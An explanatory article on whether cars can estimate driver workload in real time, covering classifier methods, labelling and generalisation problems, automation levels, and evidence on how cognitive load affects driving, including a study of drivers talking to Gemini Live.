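# Can cars estimate driver workload in real time and act on it?

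## What is driver workload, and why would a car estimate it?

Driver workload is the share of a driver's limited mental capacity that driving and any other task take up at a given moment. Driving on a straight road on a clear afternoon takes up little of it, while a busy junction in the rain, with a child asking questions from the back seat, can take up nearly all of it. Researchers have been trying to estimate workload from inside the car since at least the early 2000s, when General Motors was working on it. They now usually train a machine-learning model on signals from the driver's eyes and body and from the vehicle. A car that continuously estimated workload could in principle time its messages and warnings better, for example by holding a text until the driver has passed the junction, or give the driver more time to take over from automated driving.

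### Demand and capacity

Workload depends on the person as well as the road. In *A Systematic Review of In-Vehicle Physiological Indices and Sensor Technology*, Sriranga, Lu and Birrell (2023) separate workload into the demands of the tasks and the impact of those demands on the person doing them. Ripper, Dvorani and colleagues, in *Driver Workload Estimation Based on Realistic In-Vehicle Sensors*, a 2019 paper from the supplier Joyson Safety Systems, compare demand with the driver's capability to process information. They add that experience, fatigue and sickness all affect workload.

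Workload can be pictured roughly as a fraction, with the demand on the driver on top and the driver's capacity underneath. The fraction grows when traffic thickens or the phone rings, because demand rises. It also grows after a bad night's sleep, even on the same road, because capacity falls. Neither quantity has a unit, so this is only a picture, but it explains why a forward-facing camera that counts the cars at a junction cannot measure workload, since it captures demand but not capacity.

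As workload nears the driver's full capacity, little is left for dealing with a surprise. Wu, Nartey and colleagues (2026) reviewed 85 studies in *Driver state detection and recognition in conditional automated driving* and report that excessive workload makes it harder for drivers to respond effectively. They also note that a request to take over from an automated car can itself add to the workload and make mistakes more likely.

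Long stretches with too little to do also cause problems. The driver's attention drifts, and when something happens, they have to work out the situation before acting. Automation makes this worse. Puertas-Ramirez, Fernandez-Matellan and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Non-Intrusive Driver State Modeling Using Personalized Physiological Signals*, cite the well-known "irony of automation", that the more reliable a system is, the harder its human supervisor finds it to keep paying attention. But Ripper and colleagues point out that monotonous traffic can raise workload too, presumably because staying attentive to an empty road takes effort. So a car should not assume by default that a low workload estimate means the driver is ready to respond.

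### Workload, distraction and drowsiness on one trip

Workload overlaps with several other driver states, as one trip can illustrate. Suppose a woman has a forty-minute drive home from work, mostly on the motorway. As she leaves town, she merges across two lanes of heavy traffic in the rain. Her workload is high, but she isn't distracted, because all her effort is going into driving.

The traffic thins on the ring road, and she looks down at the centre screen to pick some music. This is visual distraction, because her eyes have left the road. It may take little of her mental capacity, but it would still be dangerous if the car ahead braked.

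Then her brother rings about selling their parents' house. She talks hands-free, looking straight ahead, and thinks hard about money. This is cognitive distraction, in which thought or talk takes attention away from driving, even if the driver's eyes stay on the road. Her workload has gone up although nothing outside the car has changed.

After the call, the car steers itself along an empty motorway for twenty minutes. Her workload from driving drops, and at first she is only bored. Then her eyelids begin to droop. She is now drowsy, meaning she is starting to fall asleep, which can happen whether the day's driving was hard or easy.

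Cameras work well for some of this trip. Ripper and colleagues call a driver-facing camera very efficient for detecting glances into the cabin, and recommend measuring the percentage of time the driver looks at the centre of the road ahead. Eyelid closure and blinking give signs of drowsiness. The merge and the phone call are harder to detect because she is looking roughly where she should during both. Heart rate may help there. Ripper and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that the interval between heartbeats shortens as cognitive workload rises and lengthens as drivers become drowsy.

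Even a perfect workload estimate would not identify the source of the load, though, and the right response depends on the source. The merge and the phone call might both be labeled "high". The car should keep quiet during the merge, but during the call the load comes from the conversation, and a reminder to watch the road might be the right response or might just give the driver more to process. The research literature does not always separate these cases, partly because, as Sriranga and colleagues observe, experimenters can use the same secondary task to study both distraction and workload.

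### Levels 2 and 3, and the takeover request

How much a driver's state matters also depends on how much of the driving the car does. The engineering body SAE International sorts automation into six levels, from 0 (fully manual) to 5 (self-driving everywhere). At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises continuously. At Level 3, the driver may stop supervising within set conditions but must take over when prompted.

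The car asks the driver to resume control through a takeover request, usually a sound or a visual alert. According to Sriranga and colleagues, the driver then has to perceive the request, process the situation and select an action. Wu and colleagues cite an average of about six seconds for drivers to regain control when they have been busy with something else.

The argument for estimating workload looks strongest at Level 3 automation, because gaze is no longer a useful test of whether the driver is doing the job.

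According to heise's *Autonomous Driving*, German rules let a Level 3 driver watch a film or read a book in slow traffic. The open question is how quickly that driver could resume driving.

### What is on sale in late 2026

Carmakers have sold Level 3 systems to private buyers but have since largely withdrawn them. Before that, heise counted three models that offered Level 3 in Germany: the BMW 7 Series and the Mercedes S-Class and EQS. Padeanu reported in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (2026) that BMW left it out of the facelifted 7 Series, citing weak demand, though development continues. Mercedes dropped its Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, from the facelifted S-Class. In the United States, Drive Pilot had worked only up to 40 mph and only in California and Nevada, according to WardsAuto. The consultancy S&P Global (2026) blames high cost, limited usefulness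 and slow regulation, and notes that the manufacturer, not the driver, is liable while a Level 3 system is active.

Other companies are moving the opposite way. Volkswagen plans to put Level 3 in Chinese customers' cars in the second half of 2027 (Carscoops, *Volkswagen's Level 3 Debuts On Two Cars The West Will Never See*, 2026). BYD is testing Level 3 on the road at up to 120 km/h, and one of its senior vice presidents has said that commercial use could come in 2028 (TechNode, *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h*, 2026). General Motors has chosen the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ for its first eyes-off system (Walford, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*, 2026).

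Buyers today can mostly get hands-free Level 2, which carmakers often market as "Level 2+" or "2++". Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must still supervise the car. Audi's version, on the new Q9, works at up to 85 mph on approved highways. A camera on the steering column tracks the driver's eye position and head movements. If the driver looks away for too long, the alerts escalate, and if the driver still doesn't respond, the car brings itself to a controlled stop (Carscoops, *Audi Gives Its Biggest SUV Level 2 Hands-Free Driving*, 2026).

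BMW offers hands-off motorway driving at up to 130 km/h, and its drivers can confirm a lane change with a glance. Mercedes is also introducing hands-free driving, but reports from the same day in November conflict on the timing. Rivers (2026), in *Mercedes Now Available With Hands-Free Highway Driving In The U.S*, says the feature is already available in America, while Ashby (2026), in *Mercedes-Benz announces hands-free driving for Germany and the US*, says it will launch in Germany at the end of 2026 and across America in 2027.

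The driver monitoring systems in these cars, the sensors and software that judge the driver's state, mostly track the eyes and head. OpenPilot, the add-on Level 2 software that Puertas-Ramirez and colleagues used in their test car, relies on a single camera to check whether the driver is looking at the road. European Union law, which now requires distraction warnings in new cars, also encourages this approach. The woman on the phone to her brother would probably pass all of these checks because she is looking ahead.

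### What a car could do with an estimate

Proposals for using a workload estimate differ mainly in how much authority they give it. From least to most:

1. Hold back a call or message. The car delays a text or a low-priority notice until the estimate falls. A mistake costs the driver a short wait.
2. Change the timing or form of a warning. The human-machine interface (the displays, sounds, vibrations and controls through which car and driver exchange information) might give a busy driver an earlier alert, or a vibration in place of another icon.
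3. Adjust the assistance. The car might keep a longer gap to the vehicle ahead, or correct its lane position sooner. The new BMW 7 Series already does something similar with gaze: Carscoops reports that it uses eye-tracking to limit lane-keeping nudges to drifts the driver did not intend.
4. Lengthen or refuse a handover. Ripper and colleagues suggest that an estimate could show that a driver needs a longer takeover period, or that a takeover would not be safe at all. A car that refuses must have something else it can safely do, such as stopping.
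5. Take control. Ripper and colleagues also propose that automation might step in when someone driving manually is overloaded. Audi's controlled stop shows that cars already intervene on the strength of a driver's state, but its trigger is a person who has ignored a whole series of alerts, which is much plainer evidence than a statistical estimate.

### How to read a classifier's score

The estimate usually comes from a workload classifier, a trained model that assigns a stretch of sensor data, called a window, to a level such as low or high. Ripper and colleagues used 60-second windows that started 5 seconds apart, so each window shared 55 seconds of data with the one before, and a hundred windows covered just over nine minutes of driving. Puertas-Ramirez and colleagues used 30-second windows that started 3 seconds apart.

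To score a classifier, researchers compare its labels with the true ones. "True" generally means that the experimenter had set the driver a hard task at the time. A common choice is the n-back task, in which a person matches each item with the one heard n items earlier. The comparison goes into a small table, the confusion matrix. Here is an invented one for 100 windows, 20 of them with high workload:

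| | Labelled high | Labelled not high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly high | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Truly not high | 12 | 68 | 80 |
| Total | 27 | 73 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of all windows that the classifier labels correctly, which is (15 + 68) / 100, or 83%. Sensitivity is the share of truly high windows that it labels high, which is 15 / 20, or 75%. Specificity is the share of the remaining windows that it labels not high, which is 68 / 80, or 85%.

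Accuracy can be badly misleading, though it is often the headline figure in papers. A classifier that ignored its sensors and labelled every window "not high" would score 80% on this table, only three points below the real one, with a sensitivity of zero. Sensitivity and specificity also trade off against each other. Most classifiers produce a score and apply a threshold to it, and lowering the threshold catches more of the high-workload windows but raises more false alarms.

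Ripper and colleagues report that their model was 79.2% accurate at telling plain driving from driving with a 2-back task, but that figure alone doesn't show which kind of error made up the rest. Wu and colleagues found that studies across the field report measures too inconsistently for their results to be compared.

### Four practical tests

An estimate must meet four requirements before a car can sensibly act on it. One is that it must work on new drivers, because the people who buy the car were not in the training data. Work by Puertas-Ramirez and colleagues suggests this may be difficult. They classified awareness, a state related to workload, in four drivers on public highways. Accuracy averaged 92.68% with models trained on a single driver's data and 54% with models trained on data from several drivers.

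It must also work in real cabins, with vibration, changing light and people who fidget. Of the 32 studies that Sriranga and colleagues reviewed, 21 took place in simulators.

A long window also delays the estimate. For the first half minute after a driver's workload jumps, a 60-second window still contains mostly data from before the jump, whereas an average takeover takes only about six seconds.

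The last test is how much harm errors do, which depends on which of the five uses the manufacturer intends. The twelve false alarms in the table would delay a few texts if the car were only holding back messages. In a car that takes control whenever the label is "high", with a new window every 5 seconds, they could cause up to twelve needless interventions in under ten minutes.

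## How does a classifier learn to recognise workload?

A workload classifier learns from labelled examples. Researchers record drivers in conditions they take to be easy or hard, label each stretch of data "low" or "high", and train an algorithm to find patterns that separate the two. The algorithm learns to predict these labels rather than workload itself, so if the labels are poor, it can score well and still detect something other than workload.

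### General Motors' proposal

*Driver Cognitive Workload Estimation* (Zhang, Owechko and Zhang, 2004) proposed using machine learning to build workload estimators, which engineers at General Motors and elsewhere had been designing by hand. The engineers usually studied one measure at a time, such as how far the car wanders in its lane, and then combined the few that correlated with workload into an index.

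Zhang and colleagues objected that a measure can be informative about workload without correlating with it. Their example was fixation duration, the time the eye rests on one spot, which some studies had found to lengthen under load and others to shorten. If load makes some fixations unusually long and others unusually short, the average may hardly change, and a simple correlation will miss the effect. An algorithm that splits the range of durations into intervals can still use the measure.

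The researchers tested the idea on data from twelve students in a desktop simulator. In some 30-second periods, the students drove while naming words that began with a given letter, or while going through the alphabet in their heads to find letters with a certain feature, such as a horizontal line. In others they only drove. The researchers computed 34 features from the 535 usable periods. The model was right 71% of the time with 1.9-second windows, 78% with 7.5-second windows and 81.2% with 30-second windows. Gaze and pupil features alone reached 80%. Driving features alone, such as speed and steering, reached 60%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

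These figures come from forty-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into forty parts and tests a model on each part after training it on the rest. There were only twelve students, so the test data must have included people who were also in the training data. Zhang and colleagues thought a system should adapt to each driver, and saw automatic learning as the way to do it.

### One window, from raw signal to verdict

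If the woman's car carried a full set of laboratory sensors, they could record thirty seconds of data from the middle of her phone call with her brother.

The sensors record at different rates, so their data must first be aligned in time. In *REVELIO*, Oppelt, Foltyn and colleagues sampled the heart's electrical activity 2,000 times a second and the eyes 250 times a second, and filmed the face at 25 frames a second. They ran the devices from a common clock and resampled every signal to 100 values a second. The driver's thirty seconds of data then become a table with 3,000 rows and one column per signal.

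Next comes cleaning. Meteier, Capallera and colleagues (2021), in *Classification of Drivers' Workload Using Physiological Signals in Conditional Automation*, kept only heart activity between 3 and 45 cycles a second, which removes slow drift and high-frequency noise. For breathing they kept 0.1 to 0.35 cycles a second, or 6 to 21 breaths a minute. Blinks leave gaps in the eye data, which the software has to fill or mark. (A sensor that stops working altogether is a separate problem.)

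The software then reduces the cleaned signals to features, each a single number for the whole window. The last column below follows earlier findings compiled by He, Wang and colleagues in *Classification of Driver Cognitive Load*.

| Feature | How to get it from the window | Usual change under load |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | Find the sharp peak of each beat, average the gaps between peaks in seconds, divide 60 by the result | Rises |
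| Skin conductance | Average the level; count the brief surges caused by sweat | Rises |
| Pupil size | Average the diameter of both pupils | Grows |
| Gaze spread | Take the standard deviation of horizontal gaze position | Shrinks |
| Steering reversals | Count how often the wheel changes direction | Rises |

None of these measures is specific to workload. Pupils also respond to light, and skin conductance responds to any kind of arousal. Average speed does not change in a consistent direction, since drivers under load sped up in one study that He and colleagues cite and slowed down in another.

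A raw value also means little without knowing the person. A heart rate of 82 might be high for one driver and ordinary for another. He and colleagues therefore standardised each feature against the same driver's data from a drive with no extra task:

z = (x − m) / s

Here x is the raw value, m is that driver's mean without a task, and s is the standard deviation around that mean. Suppose the woman's heart rate is 82 and her no-task mean is 70, with a standard deviation of 6. Her z is 2, well above her normal range. A man with the same heart rate, a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 4 has a z of only 0.5.

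The formula needs a stretch of driving known to be free of extra load, and a car has no such record for a new driver. Meteier and colleagues recorded their baseline while people sat through five quiet minutes before the experiment. They gave the model each feature both as measured and as the difference from that baseline. Oppelt and colleagues also tried standardising each window against itself, which needs no earlier data. Their main score fell only from 0.83 to 0.81, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But this method sets the average pupil size in every window to zero, so the model can detect changes in the woman's pupils during the window but not that they were wide throughout.

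The classifier turns the standardised values into a probability of high workload, perhaps 0.71. With a threshold of 0.5, the verdict is "high".

The next window produces another probability a few seconds later, and successive values tend to jump about, so a car would normally smooth them before acting. Suppose five windows in a row give 0.35, 0.62, 0.41, 0.71 and 0.78. Taken singly, these values switch the classification from low to high, back to low and then to high again. Averaging the latest three values gives 0.46, 0.58 and 0.63 at the third, fourth and fifth windows, so the smoothed classification changes only once. That change comes at the fourth window, two windows after the raw output first crossed the threshold.

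### Decision trees and deep networks

General Motors' model was a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions about the features. The algorithm picks each question by how much it reduces uncertainty, which it measures as entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of windows in class i. Ten windows, five high and five low, have an entropy of 1. Suppose the question "is the pupil wider than usual?" splits them into a group with four high and one low, and another with one high and four low. Each group has an entropy of 0.72, so the question gains 0.28. The algorithm tries every feature and cut-off, keeps the best, and repeats the process inside each group.

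Quirks in the training data can easily distort a single tree, so researchers combine many. Zhang and colleagues used boosting, in which each new tree concentrates on the windows that earlier trees got wrong. A random forest grows each tree on a different random sample of the data and averages their predictions. Such ensembles can handle small datasets, and researchers can fairly easily check which features they rely on. In the General Motors tree, the feature that appeared most often was the variation in pupil diameter.

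Deep networks can learn from raw signals instead of hand-made features. Oppelt and colleagues gave theirs all 100 values a second, and it learned its own features from them. In principle, such a network can detect patterns nobody thought to compute, such as a particular timing between breath and heartbeat, but it is harder to find out which patterns it has learned.

The evidence gives little reason to prefer either approach. A study by He and colleagues reached 97.8% accuracy on three levels of load with a random forest. Their recurrent network, a type built for sequences, scored above 91% and took more than eighty times as long to train. But both models used hand-made features, so the study did not test raw signals. Oppelt and colleagues compared three deep network designs on raw signals, which scored between 0.83 and 0.86. They concluded that the choice of sensors and setting matters more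 than the choice of network.

### Where the labels come from

Most labels record which task the driver was doing. The n-back memory task is popular because its difficulty is easy to adjust, from one remembered item to three. It loads working memory in a controlled way and barely involves the eyes. Driving in traffic also loads the eyes and hands, and seldom requires drivers to memorise strings of digits.

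The label is also valid only if the driver is trying. In *What's on your mind?* (2022), Gomaa, Rupp and colleagues gave 45 people 1-, 2- and 3-back tasks in a simulator. Average performance fell from 0.96 to 0.85 to 0.36, so the levels differed in difficulty. Average heart rate was 77.5 beats a minute on the 1-back, then 82.5 and 83.0 on the harder two. Using heart data, the model distinguished the 1-back from the 2-back with about 72% accuracy in people it had not trained on, but it could not distinguish the 2-back from the 3-back. Gomaa and colleagues suggest that the drivers had reached saturation. With performance at 0.36, some may have given up, and "high" would then be the wrong label for them.

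Even a driver who tries hard doesn't put in the same effort throughout a task. Zhang and colleagues labelled every second of a task period "high", though they acknowledged that attention probably shifted back and forth during it. They called this labelling the best they could do.

Drivers can instead rate their own workload in a questionnaire. The NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. It measures the workload that a particular driver experienced, which the n-back level cannot. But drivers fill it in afterwards, so one score covers the whole task and doesn't show a twenty-second spike. People also use the scales differently.

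Researchers often use the questionnaire to check their task labels, and sometimes the ratings don't support them. Oppelt and colleagues had people play the cooking game *Overcooked! 2*, labelling the easy level "low" and the medium level "high". Players did not rate the medium level significantly harder. The model didn't separate the two either, giving average probabilities of 0.59 and 0.55. It may have missed a real difference in workload, or the labels may have been wrong.

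Repeated self-ratings capture some of the rises and falls in workload that a questionnaire misses. Drivers give a quick numerical rating at regular intervals, every ten seconds in the CL-Drive dataset. But this interrupts them, adds a small task, and depends on them noticing their own workload when they have the least attention to spare.

The detection-response task, standardised internationally as ISO 17488, measures drivers' spare capacity without asking them to rate it. Every three to five seconds a small light or vibration comes on, and the driver presses a button strapped to one finger. Slow or missed presses suggest that little capacity is left. The method picks up load from any source, including traffic, and researchers working with Jaguar Land Rover have used a modified version of a related task on real roads. However, a 30-second window contains only seven or eight presses, so one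 lapse can change the workload label. Pressing the button is also a second task that can interfere with driving, and a slow press may reflect boredom.

The choice of label limits what researchers can claim a model measures. Oppelt and colleagues checked whether their model's output on the n-back followed people's own ratings. It did, but only because both rose with the difficulty level, and the link was no longer significant once they accounted for that level. They had evidence that the model tracked the task's difficulty, but not that it tracked how hard a given person found the task.

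### When the model learns the task instead

Meteier and colleagues ran an early test under conditional automation (Level 3). Ninety people, mostly students, sat in a simulator while the car drove itself for twenty minutes through a replica of Yosemite National Park and issued six takeover requests. Half of them counted backwards aloud from 3,645 in twos, at about 23 numbers a minute, while the others only monitored the road. Those who counted rated their workload higher, at 4.64 out of 10 against 3.90, and the gap was much wider on the mental demand scale.

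The model used heart, skin and breathing signals to classify drivers by group. It reached 95% with 4-minute windows and 84% with 30-second windows.

With one window covering the whole drive, the classifier reached 88% accuracy from breathing alone. Speech may explain this result, because the drivers who were counting did so aloud, and people take quick breaths in and long breaths out when they talk. A model that detected only speech would have scored perfectly in this experiment. On the road, it would flag a driver singing along to the radio and miss one silently worrying about a hospital appointment. Meteier and colleagues acknowledge that speaking may have changed the breathing, and limit their claim to workload caused by a continuous verbal task.

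Another possible shortcut was to recognise the person instead of the workload. Each person stayed in one group throughout, so all of that person's windows had the same label. At 30 seconds, everyone contributed forty windows. Meteier and colleagues split the data into ten parts for testing but describe no step to keep one person's windows together. If those windows were spread across the parts, this shortcut could have inflated the results for shorter windows. It cannot explain the 94% they got from 20-minute windows, because each driver supplied only one.

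To limit speech, He and colleagues had drivers count matches silently and give the answer only at the end of each 25-second task. However, each level of difficulty had its own drive, so the model could also have used anything that drifted between drives, such as the skin's contact with an electrode, to distinguish the levels. They tested on the last tenth of the data from each driver at each level, so the training data included every driver in every drive. Their result of 97.8% shows that the model could distinguish the three drives for drivers in its training data, which is much weaker than showing that it could recognise workload.

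### Training in one setting and testing in another

Changing the task and checking whether the model still works can expose such shortcuts. Oppelt and colleagues built REVELIO, a dataset and testing procedure, for this purpose. It combines 96 sessions from 83 people who did the n-back and either drove in a simulator or played two video games, all recorded with the same types of sensor. Every test used people absent from the training data.

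They report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. This is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen high-load window a higher score than a randomly chosen low-load one. Unlike accuracy, it does not depend on a threshold. The results below come from one of their networks, using body signals and eye tracking.

| Trained on | Tested on n-back | Tested on driving | Tested on gaming |
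|---|---|---|---|
| n-back | 0.831 | 0.379 | 0.756 |
| Driving | 0.716 | 0.851 | 0.592 |
| Gaming | 0.801 | 0.463 | 0.813 |
| All three | 0.808 | 0.845 | 0.805 |

The model does reasonably well when it is trained and tested in the same setting. The model trained on the n-back task also works on the games, but it does worse than chance on driving. Given one high-load and one low-load driving window, it ranked them in the wrong order about 62% of the time.

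Pupil size may be part of the reason. On its own, it scored 0.80 on the n-back but 0.64 on driving, where Oppelt and colleagues suspect that changing light and constant scanning made it unreliable. A model that learned to associate wide pupils with high load in a steadily lit room could easily misjudge someone watching a moving road scene.

The probabilities were as bad as the rankings. A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so that of a hundred windows given 80%, about eighty are truly high. To measure this, Oppelt and colleagues sorted the predictions into fifteen bins by stated probability. In each bin they compared the average stated probability with the share of windows that were truly high, then averaged the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

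calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |share truly high_b − average probability_b|

where n_b is the number of windows in bin b and N is the total. Suppose 60 windows get a probability of 0.9 but only half are high, while another 40 get 0.2 and a fifth are high. The first gap is 0.4 and the second is zero, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24.

Across the three network designs, models trained on the n-back had errors of 0.04 to 0.06 on the n-back and 0.48 to 0.54 on driving. A model that ignored its sensors and always answered 50% could not have an error above 0.50. This matters if a car is meant to act only when the model is confident, because the stated confidence did not show that the model was unreliable on driving.

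Training on varied tasks was not enough for a network to recognise workload well during driving. When Oppelt and colleagues trained a network on the n-back and both games but not on driving, it scored 0.41 on driving, compared with 0.88 for the same network trained on driving.

Part of the loss came from differences between the recordings. The driving and gaming studies used different people at different times, and both included the n-back. When a model trained on one study's n-back was tested on the other's, its score fell by 0.09 to 0.22, although the task was the same. The score for facial expressions on the n-back was 0.85 in the driving study and 0.54 in the gaming study, a gap that Oppelt and colleagues attribute largely to camera framing and lighting. But they estimate that differences between the recordings explain only about a fifth of the loss on driving.

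All the "low" windows in the driving data came from resting baselines, so the model was separating driving from rest, not hard driving from easy driving. Its score of 0.851 may therefore overstate how well it recognises workload. The same labels may also understate how well the n-back model does, since that model had learned a different contrast.

The n-back results are more encouraging in one respect, because they show that a model can learn a graded measure of workload, at least within that task. Oppelt and colleagues trained a model on only the easiest and hardest levels, then tested it on the 2-back. The average probability of high workload it predicted was 0.58 for the 2-back, between 0.39 for the easiest level and 0.65 for the hardest.

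To fix a laboratory model like this one, a manufacturer would have to train it on labelled driving data. Recalibration might lower every probability of 0.9 to 0.6, but it would leave the windows in the same order, and that order was wrong for driving. In REVELIO, adding other people's driving sessions to the training set raised the score on driving to 0.845 and cut the calibration error to between 0.06 and 0.10, though those sessions came from the same simulator, with the same sensors and kind of labels.

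## Does high workload mean worse driving or a slower takeover?

Even a classifier that always labelled workload correctly would help assess safety only if drivers under high workload drove worse or took over more slowly. Sometimes they do, but on an easy road mental load tends to make people steer more steadily, and it slows some responses while barely affecting others.

### Lane keeping in calm and windy conditions

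A driver may well keep her lane better during a phone call than before it. Ward, Cooper and Strayer (2013), in *Hierarchical Control and Driving*, cite a dozen studies in which lane keeping improved as cognitive load rose, and they ran an experiment to find out why.

Their explanation is that two control loops run a skilled activity. The inner loop is automatic, and attention disrupts it. For example, expert typists get worse when they attend to individual keystrokes. The outer loop needs attention and handles whatever is unpredictable. On a calm, straight road, the inner loop can keep an experienced driver in lane, so a task that draws attention away should help. In gusty wind, the driver also needs the outer loop, so the same task should do harm.

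Twenty-seven people drove a simulator along a straight three-lane highway with the speed fixed at 68 mph. Each completed nine five-minute drives, one for each combination of three wind levels and three task levels. There was either no wind, a steady 40 mph crosswind with gusts in a single rhythm, or the same crosswind with gusts in three rhythms at once. The drivers either had no extra task, repeated each number they heard, or did the 2-back.

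With no wind, the car's position in the lane varied less as the memory task got harder, but in the strongest gusts it varied more. In the middle condition the two effects cancelled out. Averaged over all wind levels, workload had no significant effect on lane keeping. The interaction between wind and workload was large, with a partial eta squared of 0.48 (the variation due to the effect, divided by that variation plus the unexplained variation).

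A classifier trained on calm simulator roads might therefore learn that steady steering means high load, and mistake high load for low load on a windy day. Markkula and Engström (2017), in *Simulating effects of arousal on lane keeping*, describe drowsiness as having the opposite effect on lane keeping from cognitive load, which makes load harder still to infer from steering. Having the car correct its lane position sooner when the driver is loaded, as has been proposed, might help in gusts, but on a calm road the car would be correcting a fault that load tends to reduce.

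### Which responses slow down

Engström, Markkula and Victor (2017) reviewed the experimental literature in *Effects of cognitive load on driving performance* and proposed a broader rule, the cognitive control hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, cognitive load impairs the parts of driving that need deliberate control but does not affect, or even improves, the automatic parts. A response becomes automatic through practice if the same sight consistently requires the same action. For example, drivers almost always have to brake when the car ahead quickly looks larger. Brake lights are a less consistent cue because drivers often don't need to respond when they come on.

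The hypothesis predicts that load will delay a driver's reaction to brake lights, but not to a looming object. *Simulating the effect of cognitive load on braking responses* (Engström, Markkula and colleagues, 2018) describes several experiments that fit this prediction. In one, the car ahead braked with its brake lights disabled, and load affected drivers' reactions only when something further up the road had given them a clue. In another, an obstacle was hidden behind a bend. Load slowed the reactions of drivers who had passed a warning sign, apparently because they made less use of it, but not of drivers who had seen no sign. The researchers knew of no realistic experiment in which load had delayed braking for an unexpected looming object.

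Many other experiments have found that load delays braking, by anything from 50 to 1,500 milliseconds. An earlier meta-analysis, which the 2018 paper reproduces, traced most of this spread to the time gap between the two cars when the leading one began to brake. It fitted two lines to the average response times, in milliseconds, with the gap in seconds:

no extra task: response time = 445 × gap + 286

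under load: response time = 882 × gap − 112

| Gap to the car ahead | No extra task | Under load | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 731 ms | 770 ms | 39 ms |
| 2 seconds | 1,176 ms | 1,652 ms | 476 ms |
| 3 seconds | 1,621 ms | 2,534 ms | 913 ms |

At 85 km/h, a car travels about 11 metres during the delay at a two-second gap and about one metre during the delay at a one-second gap. These lines are based on only ten comparisons from five studies, and the gaps were partly estimated because the original papers reported them incompletely.

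Engström and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model in which evidence, A, builds up until it reaches 1 and the driver brakes:

dA/dt = w₁ × (expansion rate of the car ahead) + w₂ × (brake lights on) + c + noise

The weights w₁ and w₂ are the strengths of the two learned habits, the first strong and the second weak. The term c is a boost from deliberate control, and it drops to zero when another task is using that control. With that boost, an undistracted driver can respond to the brake lights almost at once, while a loaded driver has to wait until the car ahead looks noticeably bigger, which takes longer when it is further away. The researchers tuned the model to reproduce the pattern in the meta-analysis, so its success shows only that the explanation could be right.

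If it is right, drivers under high workload mainly lose the benefit of early clues. *Let Complexity Bring Clarity* gives adapting to traffic signs and to events further down the road as examples of what suffers. A driver who misses these clues may still brake promptly when the danger is close, but has less room to do so.

The hypothesis also raises a problem for classifiers trained on button presses from the detection-response task. Nilsson, Ljung Aust and Engström, two of them at Volvo Cars, found that load slowed these presses but not braking for a car ahead that stopped unexpectedly. They think results from the button task should not be generalised to real emergencies. A model trained on the presses might predict slow presses correctly but predict poorly whether the driver would brake in time.

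### Hands-free calls and crash risk

The disagreement is sharpest over phone calls. Monk, Ayala and colleagues (2026) summarise both bodies of evidence in *Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent*. In experiments, people who are talking react moderately more slowly to hazards and detect fewer objects at the edge of their vision. Hands-free calls and conversations with a passenger have similar effects, and speaking interferes more than listening.

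Naturalistic studies record people's everyday driving, then compare what drivers were doing before crashes and near-crashes with what they were doing at other times. According to Monk and colleagues, these studies have repeatedly found no increase in risk during hands-free calls. Tasks that take the driver's eyes off the road or hands off the wheel, such as handling a phone, do raise the risk.

Those who trust the naturalistic results explain the gap by arguing that drivers compensate. Drivers on a call may slow down, leave more room or stop talking when the road gets difficult, but they can't do so in an experiment that fixes their speed and conversation. Talking may also help keep a bored driver alert.

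Ward and colleagues instead suspect that the problem lies in the measures. Crashes are rare, so naturalistic studies partly rely on substitutes such as sudden lane deviations and kerb strikes. If load steadies lane keeping, these substitutes will understate the harm from a phone call. They will work much better for texting, which takes the eyes off the road, and simulator and naturalistic studies agree best on texting.

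Both explanations could be partly true. The objection about substitutes applies less to studies that count actual crashes, but those studies include few crashes and could miss a modest increase in risk. Drivers also choose when to make calls, and if they tend to call on quiet roads, a comparison with the rest of their driving mixes the effect of the call with the effect of the road. The cognitive control hypothesis offers another reason for the gap. Many experiments have tested deliberate responses, which load slows, while avoiding a real collision may depend more on automatic responses.

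Even if a workload classifier detected the woman's phone call perfectly, the car would have little evidence that she was more likely to crash than before her brother called. A "high" workload label would not be enough to justify warning her to end the call.

### Talking to Gemini Live

Voice assistants built on large language models can now hold long conversations with drivers. In the same January 2026 paper, Monk and colleagues tested Gemini Live, Google's conversational assistant, on public roads around Bowie, Maryland. Google paid for the study, helped conceive it and employs two of the five authors. The other three work for the consultancy Exponent.

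The researchers recruited 32 drivers to get a sample of 24, balanced by age and sex. Each drove a Chevrolet Trailblazer along a route with light traffic and speed limits of 45 mph or less. They drove with only a navigation display, while on hands-free calls, while asking Gemini single questions, and while having longer conversations with it. As a demanding comparison, they also drove while checking sums and memorising words. Throughout the drive, they did the detection-response task, pressing a button whenever a device on the collarbone vibrated.

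| Task | Vibrations missed | Difference from navigation only (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation display only | 28.7% | – |
| Hands-free call | 43.1% | 0.63 |
| Gemini, single question | 44.5% | 0.69 |
| Gemini, conversation | 43.0% | 0.63 |
| Sums and word memory | 52.3% | 1.04 |

Cohen's d expresses a difference in standard deviations, and by convention 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Talking to Gemini therefore loaded drivers about as much as a phone call did. The load did not build up over the first 14 exchanges or six minutes of a conversation. Drivers' glances at the screen averaged 0.7 seconds or less in every condition, well under the two-second limit in American guidelines.

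Monk and colleagues conclude that the results support the safe deployment of such assistants, but they did not measure braking, speed control or responses to hazards. They argue that Gemini loads drivers about as much as a hands-free call, and that naturalistic studies have found no added crash risk from those calls. Their conclusion is therefore subject to all the uncertainty in those studies. They also acknowledge that the button task distinguishes moderate levels of load poorly, so it could have missed a real difference between Gemini and a call.

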